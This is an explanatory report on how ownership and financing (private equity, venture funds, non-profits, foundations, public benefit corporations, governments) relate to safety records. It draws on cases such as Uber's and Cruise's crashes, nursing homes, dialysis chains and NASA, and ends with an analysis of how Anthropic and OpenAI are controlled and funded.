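Funds' short holding periods are a weaker explanation than they first seem. Funds typically hold a company for three to seven years whatever its industry, so the holding period can't explain the differences between industries. An upcoming sale may even encourage care if the buyer will check for problems. Companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to later list their shares, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. In an earlier draft, Bellon found that when regulatory risk fell, pollution rose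 only at companies whose funds were still far from selling.

Previous ownership could also matter, since the clearest improvement came at companies that had been publicly traded. But ManorCare had also been publicly traded before Carlyle bought it, and a Washington Post investigation found that its care got worse after the sale of its buildings.

### Do venture funds push founders to take risks?

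No published study seems to compare injuries, recalls or accidents at venture-backed companies with those at similar companies funded in other ways. Such a study would be difficult because most start-ups are small and many close within a few years. The injury study above excluded workplaces with fewer than 100 employees from its main analysis because one accident can greatly change a small workplace's injury rate.

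The closest evidence comes from young drug companies, many of which have had venture funding. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein found in 2004 that companies that had never developed a successful cancer drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but their drugs then did worse. The pattern was strongest at young companies with plenty of cash, so a shortage of money wasn't the cause. The researchers suspected that managers were reluctant to abandon their only product. Patients may therefore have joined trials of unpromising drugs, but the study didn't measure whether the trials harmed them.

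In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, legal scholars Broughman and Wansley (2023) theorize that venture funds, which can absorb many failures, persuade cautious founders to take big risks.

One tool is the preferred share, which usually entitles the fund to get its investment back before founders receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $50 million for half of a start-up. The founders can sell the company now for $60 million or take a gamble that has a 10% chance of making it worth $1.5 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. With ordinary shares, they would get $30 million from selling now, and many would take it. With preferred shares, the fund would take $50 million of the sale price and leave them $10 million. The gamble would still be worth $75 million to them on average, because if it succeeded the fund would give up its priority and split the proceeds equally.

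In return, according to Broughman and Wansley, funds make failure less painful for founders. They let founders sell some shares early, keep them in charge through bad years and help them find a new job if the company closes. Start-ups can then grow recklessly fast, put off legal compliance or sell an illegal product in the hope that the law will change. Customers and the public bear some of the risk without agreeing to it. The argument is coherent, but much of the evidence for it consists of well-known scandals, and several of these, such as the one at the office-rental company WeWork, mainly cost investors money.

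Venture funds can also restrain founders. In the older theory that Broughman and Wansley challenge, funds take board seats, provide only enough money for the next year or two, and replace founders who perform badly. In *Startup Governance*, Pollman (2019) explains why this supervision can fail. Early on, a board has little reason to pay for compliance, because the company may never have a product to sell. Later, the directors need the company's value to keep rising so it can raise more money. Funds also compete to invest in the best start-ups, and a director known for being strict may miss the next deal. Directors may also have many companies to supervise, and in 2018 one venture capitalist sat on 18 boards.

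Pollman cautions that nobody knows how common these failures are, because most boardroom problems stay private. She adds that directors have good reason to enforce the rules when misconduct threatens a profitable sale or stock market listing.

That is part of a broader counter-argument that young companies depend on trust to survive. Boeing survived two crashes because airlines needed its planes and it had other products. A start-up with one product, little cash and a permit that regulators can withdraw may not survive even one.

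The threat that an accident would close a company protects the public less when the company is likely to fail anyway. Suppose a start-up will be worth $500 million if it reaches its next goal in time and nothing if it doesn't. With careful testing, it has a 20% chance of success and an expected value of $100 million. Skipping some tests raises the chance to 40% but adds a 5% risk of an accident that would close the company. Its expected value is then 0.40 × 0.95 × $500 million, or $190 million, so its owners gain by taking the risk.

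### Uber's fatal crash in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and programmed its own system to wait a second before reacting to a sudden hazard, so that the car would not brake for false alarms.

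Uber relied on a human operator to prevent accidents, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its operators, and attributed both failures to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

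The case fits Pollman's description of a company that puts growth before controls, but Uber was not a typical start-up. It was nine years old and worth tens of billions of dollars, with a sovereign wealth fund and the Japanese investor SoftBank among its shareholders. The self-driving unit was a division of Uber and did not have to raise its own money. Investors had forced out Uber's co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, nine months before the crash, and one venture fund, Benchmark, had sued him for allegedly concealing mismanagement. Replacing him did not fix the unit's safety problems in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB didn't investigate whether investors had influenced the decisions that led to it.

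### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Employees tried to show officials a video of the crash, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings, and the employees did not mention the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not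 find that employees had intended to deceive them. In a November 2024 settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, including $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in the criminal case. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. This supports the argument that a young company depends on trust, although Cruise was not candid despite depending on it.

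Cruise began as a venture-backed start-up, but GM, a listed carmaker, had owned most of it since 2016. In 2018 SoftBank's investment fund agreed to put in $900 million at once and another $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial use, which gave Cruise a financial reason to launch quickly. GM bought out SoftBank's stake in 2022, so that deal was no longer in force when the crash happened. The case is therefore at least as relevant to listed companies that own a fast-growing subsidiary as to venture capital.

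## Are non-profits and foundation-owned firms safer?

Patients tend to get somewhat better care from non-profit nursing homes and dialysis clinics than from for-profit ones. In the 1980s, savings banks owned by their depositors also took fewer risks than those owned by shareholders. But nobody seems to have compared accident rates at foundation-owned companies or public benefit corporations with those at other firms, so the case that these forms make industry safer rests mostly on theory.

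### How giving up profit can make a promise believable

A family can't watch what a nursing home's staff do at night, and a resident with dementia may be unable to complain. Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure, and argued in 1980 that it gives buyers reason to prefer a non-profit, because its managers can't keep the money they save by neglecting people. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes this as the leading economic theory of why non-profit businesses exist.

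*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the argument into a simple model. The founder of a nursing home collects the fee and then decides how much to spend on care. A court can't judge the quality of care, so families can't enforce a contract that promises it. A founder who neglects residents loses some standing in the community. The founder of a for-profit home keeps any surplus as cash, while the founder of a non-profit can spend it only on perks such as a nicer office or longer holidays.

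Suppose a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder, and the founder could cut $5,000 of care per resident.

| Per resident, per year | For-profit home | Non-profit home |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's gain from cutting $5,000 of care | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Founder's loss of standing from the cut | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Does the founder cut care? | Yes | No |
| What families will pay, knowing this | $45,000 | $60,000 |
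| Cost of care | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| Surplus | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Value to the founder, after any loss of standing | $7,000 | $10,000 |

Even a selfish founder does better with the non-profit here, because families trust it enough to pay $15,000 more.

Let *c(q)* be the cost of care of quality *q*, *b* the standing a founder loses for each unit of missing quality, and *d* the value of a dollar of perks. A for-profit founder improves care until *c′(q) = b*, and a non-profit founder until *c′(q) = b/d*. Since *d* is less than 1, the non-profit provides better care. If *d* = 0.5, the non-profit's last improvement costs twice as much as the for-profit's.

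### When the promise fails

If the founder loses nothing through neglect (*b* = 0), a non-profit will cut care too, because the founder can still spend the savings on perks. The promise also fails if the founder can later convert the home into a for-profit company and take out the money. American law restricts this, but Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge some abuses. They also expect few very profitable firms to be non-profits, because a founder with a very large surplus soon runs out of perks worth having.

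*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the model's starting assumption. Poor service takes less effort as well as less money, so a non-profit's manager can gain leisure by lowering quality. Dishonest managers can also register a non-profit as easily as honest ones can, so buyers learn little from the label. This is a good reason to doubt that non-profit status guarantees quality, but data are needed to determine whether non-profits do better on average.

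In this theory, non-profit status protects outsiders less than it protects customers. Families will pay more for a home they trust, but nobody pays a chemical plant more for protecting its neighbours. Suppose the founder in the example ran a chemical plant and could charge $60,000 whether or not it took $5,000 worth of precautions. The plant would be worth $22,000 to the founder as a for-profit and only $10,000 as a non-profit. A selfish founder would choose the for-profit form, so a non-profit plant would need a founder or donors who cared about the neighbours.

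Some founders evidently have other motives. Hwang and Lund point out that foundations control successful makers of beer, furniture and sweets, products that customers can easily judge. They argue that a clear purpose can motivate managers and employees and so replace some of the supervision shareholders provide. If they are right, the specific purpose matters a great deal, since a foundation that exists to fund scientific research has no particular reason to make a brewery safer.

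### Deaths and bedsores in nursing homes

Nursing homes provide the most evidence, because companies, charities and governments all run them. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes, a group that included government homes, in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The others had mixed results or found no clear difference.

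Comondore and colleagues then pooled the results for the four most common measures. Non-profit homes had 11% more staff or better-qualified staff, and each resident got about 25 more minutes of staff time a day. About six fewer residents per 1,000 had pressure ulcers, sores that people develop when nobody helps them change position. Non-profit homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer violations at inspections, but chance could explain those two differences.

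Results varied widely around these averages. In the staffing data, more than 90% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Comondore and colleagues couldn't explain it by country, period or the quality of the statistical adjustments.

*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on deaths, using records of 205,079 Australians who entered a care home between 2013 and 2018. It matched residents with similar ages, illnesses and past hospital visits, then followed them for a year. The risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones in big cities and 17% higher in nearby regional areas, but there was no difference in remote areas. Residents of the two kinds of home were about equally likely to need emergency care.

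Results from Germany and Sweden are weaker. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, found lower quality at for-profit homes in five of six categories. But those homes charged about 10% less, which may partly explain the lower quality. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes.

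### Is ownership the cause?

The gap could come from differences in the residents or the buildings. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes two American studies, covering almost 14,000 homes, that used patients' distance from each kind of home, much as Gupta and colleagues did for private equity. Both found that for-profit homes sent more residents to hospital, and one found that residents of for-profit homes had worse mobility and more pain. These results depend on the same assumption about distance as the private equity study.

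Some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit, as the theory predicts. Homes that became non-profit generally improved, but they had started to improve before the change. Non-profit status can't have caused that earlier improvement unless managers were already preparing for it, so better-run homes may also be more likely to become non-profit.

Lack of money doesn't seem to be why for-profit firms employ fewer staff. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at American for-profit hospitals said staffing levels weren't safe, compared with 54% at non-profits. Yet the for-profit hospitals had substantially higher profit margins. Ronald and colleagues found that among 952 for-profit nursing homes in California, the most profitable group had more serious violations than the others. These homes may have been profitable partly because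 they spent too little on care.

### Dialysis clinics bought by chains

Dialysis clinics clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Large chains, most of them for-profit, have taken over the American industry. Independent clinics fell from 86% of the total three decades ago to 21% more recently, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance*.

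Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2019), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, studied more than 1,200 of these takeovers over 12 years, using Medicare records for nearly a million patients to compare each clinic before and after its sale. They found that after a takeover, clinics replaced skilled nurses with less-skilled technicians, put fewer patients on the waiting list for a kidney transplant, and gave higher doses of the drugs that earned them the most.

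One of those drugs was Epogen, which treats anaemia but can cause heart problems at high doses. Medicare paid clinics for each dose. In the version of the study published in 2020, doses rose by 129% after a takeover. Patients were about 4% more likely to go to hospital in a given month, and survival among new patients fell by 1% to 3%. Weaker competition didn't explain the decline. Microeconomic Insights attributes the harm to the spread of the chains' methods and stresses that the payment system matters. In 2011 Medicare began paying a fixed amount per treatment, including Epogen, so clinics no longer earned more by giving extra doses.

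The takeovers don't isolate the effect of non-profit status, because many independent clinics were also for-profit. A 2002 review by P. J. Devereaux and colleagues made a more direct comparison by pooling eight studies of dialysis. It found that patients at for-profit clinics had an 8% higher risk of death than those at non-profit clinics. The review compared different clinics, so differences between their patients could explain some or all of the gap.

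### Savings banks with and without shareholders

Hansmann applied the same theory to savings and loan associations, American banks that mainly made home loans. Many were mutuals, which belonged to their depositors and had no shares to sell. Others had ordinary shareholders. Comparing the two types is a useful test of whether owners who gain from risk take more of it.

Suppose a savings bank has $3 million of its own money and makes loans that are equally likely to earn $10 million or lose $15 million. The loans lose $2.5 million on average, but shareholders gain $3.5 million on average because they can lose only their $3 million. The government's deposit insurance covers the rest of the loss if the loans fail. Depositors in a mutual savings bank have little reason to want this gamble, because they get the same interest and insurance either way. The mutual's manager has a 50% chance of losing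 the job and owns no shares that would rise if the loans paid off.

In the early 1980s, Congress let savings banks make riskier investments. Benjamin Esty, a finance professor at Harvard Business School, reported in 1997 that savings banks with shareholders had more variable profits and held more risky assets than mutuals, which have no shareholders. When mutuals converted to share ownership, their profits became more variable and their risky investments grew. Conversion may not have caused this, because managers who already wanted to take more risk may have been the most eager to convert.

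Esty measured financial risk, which isn't always harmful, and some mutuals may have been too timid to make good loans. But taxpayers paid about $124 billion after more than 1,000 savings banks failed between 1986 and 1995. Mutuals failed too, often because they had lent for decades at low fixed rates before interest rates rose. Having no shareholders gave them one less reason to gamble but didn't protect them from a bad business model.

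### Foundation-owned companies and Novo Nordisk

Industrial foundations, also called enterprise foundations, control some very large companies. Denmark has about 1,400 of these foundations, and Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that their companies account for more than 70% of the value of its stock market. The biggest of these companies is the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its foundation holds about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, so no outside investor can take the company over.

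Over decades of research, the Danish economist Steen Thomsen and several co-authors have found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and keep their managers longer than other firms, while performing about as well financially. Founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, which may explain part of the long survival. Christa Børsting and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies pay workers better and retain them longer. This could help safety, since experienced workers know the machines and companies with little debt can afford repairs. But no published study seems to have compared their injuries, recalls or accidents with those of similar companies.

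Novo Nordisk's record shows that foundation ownership doesn't prevent misconduct. When the American regulator approved the company's diabetes drug Victoza in 2010, it required Novo Nordisk to warn doctors about a possible risk of a rare thyroid cancer. In 2017 the company paid more than $58 million to settle US Justice Department claims that its sales representatives had played down the warning. A single case can't show whether Novo Nordisk is more or less careful than other drug makers, many of which have paid much larger settlements.

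The foundation doesn't isolate Novo Nordisk from the stock market either. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and cited the fall in its share price. The foundation supported the decision and later installed its own chair as chair of the company. Foundations depend on dividends to fund grants, and executives may hold shares, so both have reasons to watch profits. But the foundation can wait longer than a fund that must sell within a few years.

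### Public benefit corporations

A PBC can pay out its profits, so Hansmann's argument doesn't apply to it. It relies instead on its directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, which Delaware law makes easy to meet. A decision satisfies the statute if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Even the few stockholders who own enough shares to sue would therefore find it hard to win. Since 2020, failing to balance these interests has not by itself counted as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, which makes it harder for stockholders to win damages from directors.

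The reporting rules are just as light. A Delaware PBC must tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit. It doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires that. Some other states require similar companies to publish their reports, but when the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked about 100 of these companies in 2014, fewer than one in ten had complied.

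Investors don't seem to regard public benefit corporation (PBC) status as much of a sacrifice. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that venture funds and other investors put more than $2.5 billion into 295 PBCs between 2013 and 2019. Either these investors shared the companies' aims or they expected PBC status to change little. No published study seems to have compared accidents, injuries or recalls at PBCs with those at conventional companies.

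The food company Danone shows how little protection a mission in the charter can give. In June 2020 it adopted France's nearest equivalent to PBC status with more than 99% of shareholder votes. Nine months later, after activist investors complained about the company's performance, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. A separate body that holds votes, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, could make a mission harder to abandon.

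### Missions that drift

Non-profits have no shareholders who can remove a bad manager. Glaeser warns in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms* that non-profit boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and that many non-profits come to resemble cooperatives run for the benefit of their workers. That could make employees safer without protecting customers or neighbours.

Weak oversight can also keep poorly run organisations going. About 0.9% of for-profit American hospitals close each year, and the rate for non-profits is 0.7 percentage points lower, according to research cited by Hwang and Lund. Patients benefit when a useful hospital survives a bad year, but dangerous hospitals may survive too.

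Competition can push non-profits to pursue revenue. Ronald and colleagues report that where for-profit nursing homes dominate, some non-profit homes behave much like businesses. Where non-profit or public homes dominate, quality tends to be higher in all homes, including for-profit ones. The economist Mark Duggan found similar behaviour in California after 1990, when the state began paying hospitals much more to treat poor patients. Non-profit hospitals pursued the profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the non-profits mostly saved the extra money.

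Non-profits can also run short of money, and they can't sell shares to raise more. A charity with an old building and no reserves may have to postpone repairs that a listed company could easily afford. Studies by Rose and by Cohn and Wardlaw linked weaker finances to more accidents and injuries, and they give no reason to think non-profits are an exception. A fair comparison should therefore be between non-profits and for-profit firms with similar finances.

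### Governments and the space shuttle

Government bodies have no shareholders, but their safety record isn't uniformly better. *Resident funding and care home quality* found that English homes run by local councils were 2.18 times as likely to earn one of the top two inspection ratings as for-profit homes, and charities' homes 1.35 times as likely. In Australia, Rahja and colleagues found that residents of government homes went to hospital less often than residents of other homes, which can mean that a home prevents illness or that it fails to get sick people to a doctor. In regional areas near cities, residents of government homes had a 20% higher risk of death than residents of non-profit homes.

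NASA lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts under pressure to keep to a schedule. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. NASA had promised cheap, frequent flights and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, although it had managed only nine in 1985. The presidential commission on the accident found that this goal had strained the agency's staff and its supply of spare parts.

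Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did have public shareholders. The night before the launch, its engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer, NASA, which as a government agency had no profit to make.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The investigation board found that managers were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19,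 2004, and NASA had given them a screen saver that counted down to that date.

The board traced much of this pressure to the White House and Congress. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and the government had made further support for the station depend on NASA keeping to its budget and schedule. NASA's managers had no share price to protect, but they still had to satisfy the programme's funders.

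## Who finances and controls the leading AI companies?

Outside investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the leading AI companies, but they can't choose the board at most of them. Founders hold the deciding votes at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The companies also differ in how much new money they need. Anthropic could pay its computing bills for the next year several times over, while OpenAI has had trouble completing its latest funding round.

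### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares, according to Anthropic (2026).

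Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status alone doesn't make directors answer to the public, so it gave a trust the power to elect directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before listing, describes five classes of shares.

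| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

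The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, enough to win it alone, so selling new Anthropic shares to raise money doesn't weaken their control.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, which generally gain votes only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

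In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times, where a family trust has long held shares that elect most of the directors. The Times family also has a financial stake through its shares, whereas Anthropic's trust can't profit from its share.

### The trust and the seventh director

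Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees manage it for a stated aim rather than for particular people, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another trustee was appointed shortly before the listing.

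Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three on its own, and the founders control the general vote, which fills another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

The trust's majority therefore depends on a director whom the founders can block. Listed companies normally need independent directors on their nominating committees, but Nasdaq exempts a company when one holder controls its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the seventh director sided with the founders in a dispute, the trust's three directors would be outvoted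 even if the trust replaced them.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has expired, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor who wanted to take over would have to win more than one election.

### Who can overrule the trust, and who can enforce it?

For years, outsiders couldn't tell how secure the trust was, because Anthropic hadn't published the agreement that governs it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that outsiders didn't know how large a majority this required. The agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no rule in the company's charter letting other shareholders override the trust and concluded that any such rule must be in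 the agreement.

Anthropic published the agreement with its S-1 three weeks later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That settles part of the old worry, since investors who have only bought shares on the stock exchange can't remove the trust. But the founders and employees can, and they are also the people whose wealth depends most on Anthropic's share price. Employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

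An outside shareholder who thinks the trustees are breaking the agreement will find it hard to sue. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

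Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). If half of that value were in shares that count towards the threshold, a group would need $80 billion of those shares to reach it. Menlo and Lightspeed, two of Anthropic's main venture investors, would fall short even if they combined their stakes. Amazon's and Google's shares would not count, because they have no votes.

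The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement. But if all three ignored it, probably nobody else could make them follow it. Lawsuits over the directors' balancing duty are subject to the much lower threshold in Delaware's PBC law, not the 10% rule.

### Who decides whether Anthropic releases a model?

Control of the board matters for safety only if it affects what the company releases. According to Sharma's summary of the filing, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each new model before release for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict who can use it or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White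 House official.

Management usually makes the final decision. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires reports on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

An exception applies if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model would add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report. An outside check is sensible here because competition makes that argument tempting. Once one company had released a dangerous model, every rival could use the argument to justify releasing its own.

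Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't determine directors' or managers' everyday decisions, and would have to go through the effort of removing directors if it disagreed with them. Outside the exception in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Gadinis's description seems closer to how the trust works.

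Sharma considers the trust's right to elect directors a substantial power, but asks what would happen if the safety team wanted more tests and the delay would make Anthropic miss a revenue target. Anthropic's policy names who decides. Sharma wants companies to also state what evidence triggers a pause, who can override the pause, and what happens to a manager who ignores it.

Mowshowitz is more sceptical about the trustees themselves, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also thinks the filing plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to attract investors might be cautious about promising to lose money, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis.

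The case for Anthropic's structure is strongest when the threat is a hostile takeover or a campaign by activist investors. Anthropic's shareholders would have much less power to get a chief executive removed than Danone's had. The case is weaker if the founders change their minds. Gadinis adds that a stock market listing may help, because many more people will ask Anthropic questions and the company will have legal and commercial reasons to answer.

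### Anthropic's cash and computing bills

Before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but most of that was an accounting effect, because investors held notes they could exchange for shares and the notes had risen in value with the company.

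Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Added to the $131 billion, that makes about $248 billion. This is three and a half times the $70.7 billion that the company's contracts, mostly for computing, require it to pay in the year from October 2026, so it could make those payments without selling more shares.

Sharma recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion a year, or about $17.4 billion every 90 days. It could pay that from its cash even if it had no revenue for those 90 days, and a delayed release wouldn't stop all its revenue. Salaries and other costs would add to the total, but a pause of a few months wouldn't threaten the company's survival.

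Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger. They had reached roughly $900 billion by the final prospectus, up from about $800 billion in Mowshowitz's account of the October filing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has therefore promised to pay for growth it hasn't achieved yet, and a long pause across the whole business would be far more expensive than a 90-day delay.

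These contracts give suppliers influence even if their shares have no votes. The agreements tied as much as $30 billion of funding from Google to revenue targets, according to Rijo. By the time Google had bought its new shares, $10 billion of financing remained available. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for computing equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At that rate, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. The contracts don't show that any supplier has used its position to hurry a release, but a company with revenue targets has a reason to avoid delays.

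### OpenAI's foundation and its need for money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. These percentages have since changed as OpenAI has sold more shares.

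The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. It has more power than Anthropic's trust because no committee of founders has to approve any of the seats. But the foundation was not very separate from the company when the new structure began, since all its directors except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board.

The foundation also has a large financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, and it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Like the Danish foundations that own companies, it can use its wealth for grants, so it gains when the business grows. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company.

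The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They obtained several conditions, including that directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Directors of other PBCs must also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model, even one that would otherwise meet the company's rules. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it significantly changes how it is governed. They are public officials who don't need to own shares to act, so OpenAI has an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks. But the directors decide what counts as a safety question, and the committee depends on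 the company for much of its information.

OpenAI needs this protection more than Anthropic does, because it depends more on investors. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank would invest a total of $110 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions OpenAI had yet to meet.

By December OpenAI was again trying to raise money, this time up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion, and its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion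 and postpones IPO* (2026).

OpenAI has moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called autumn 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

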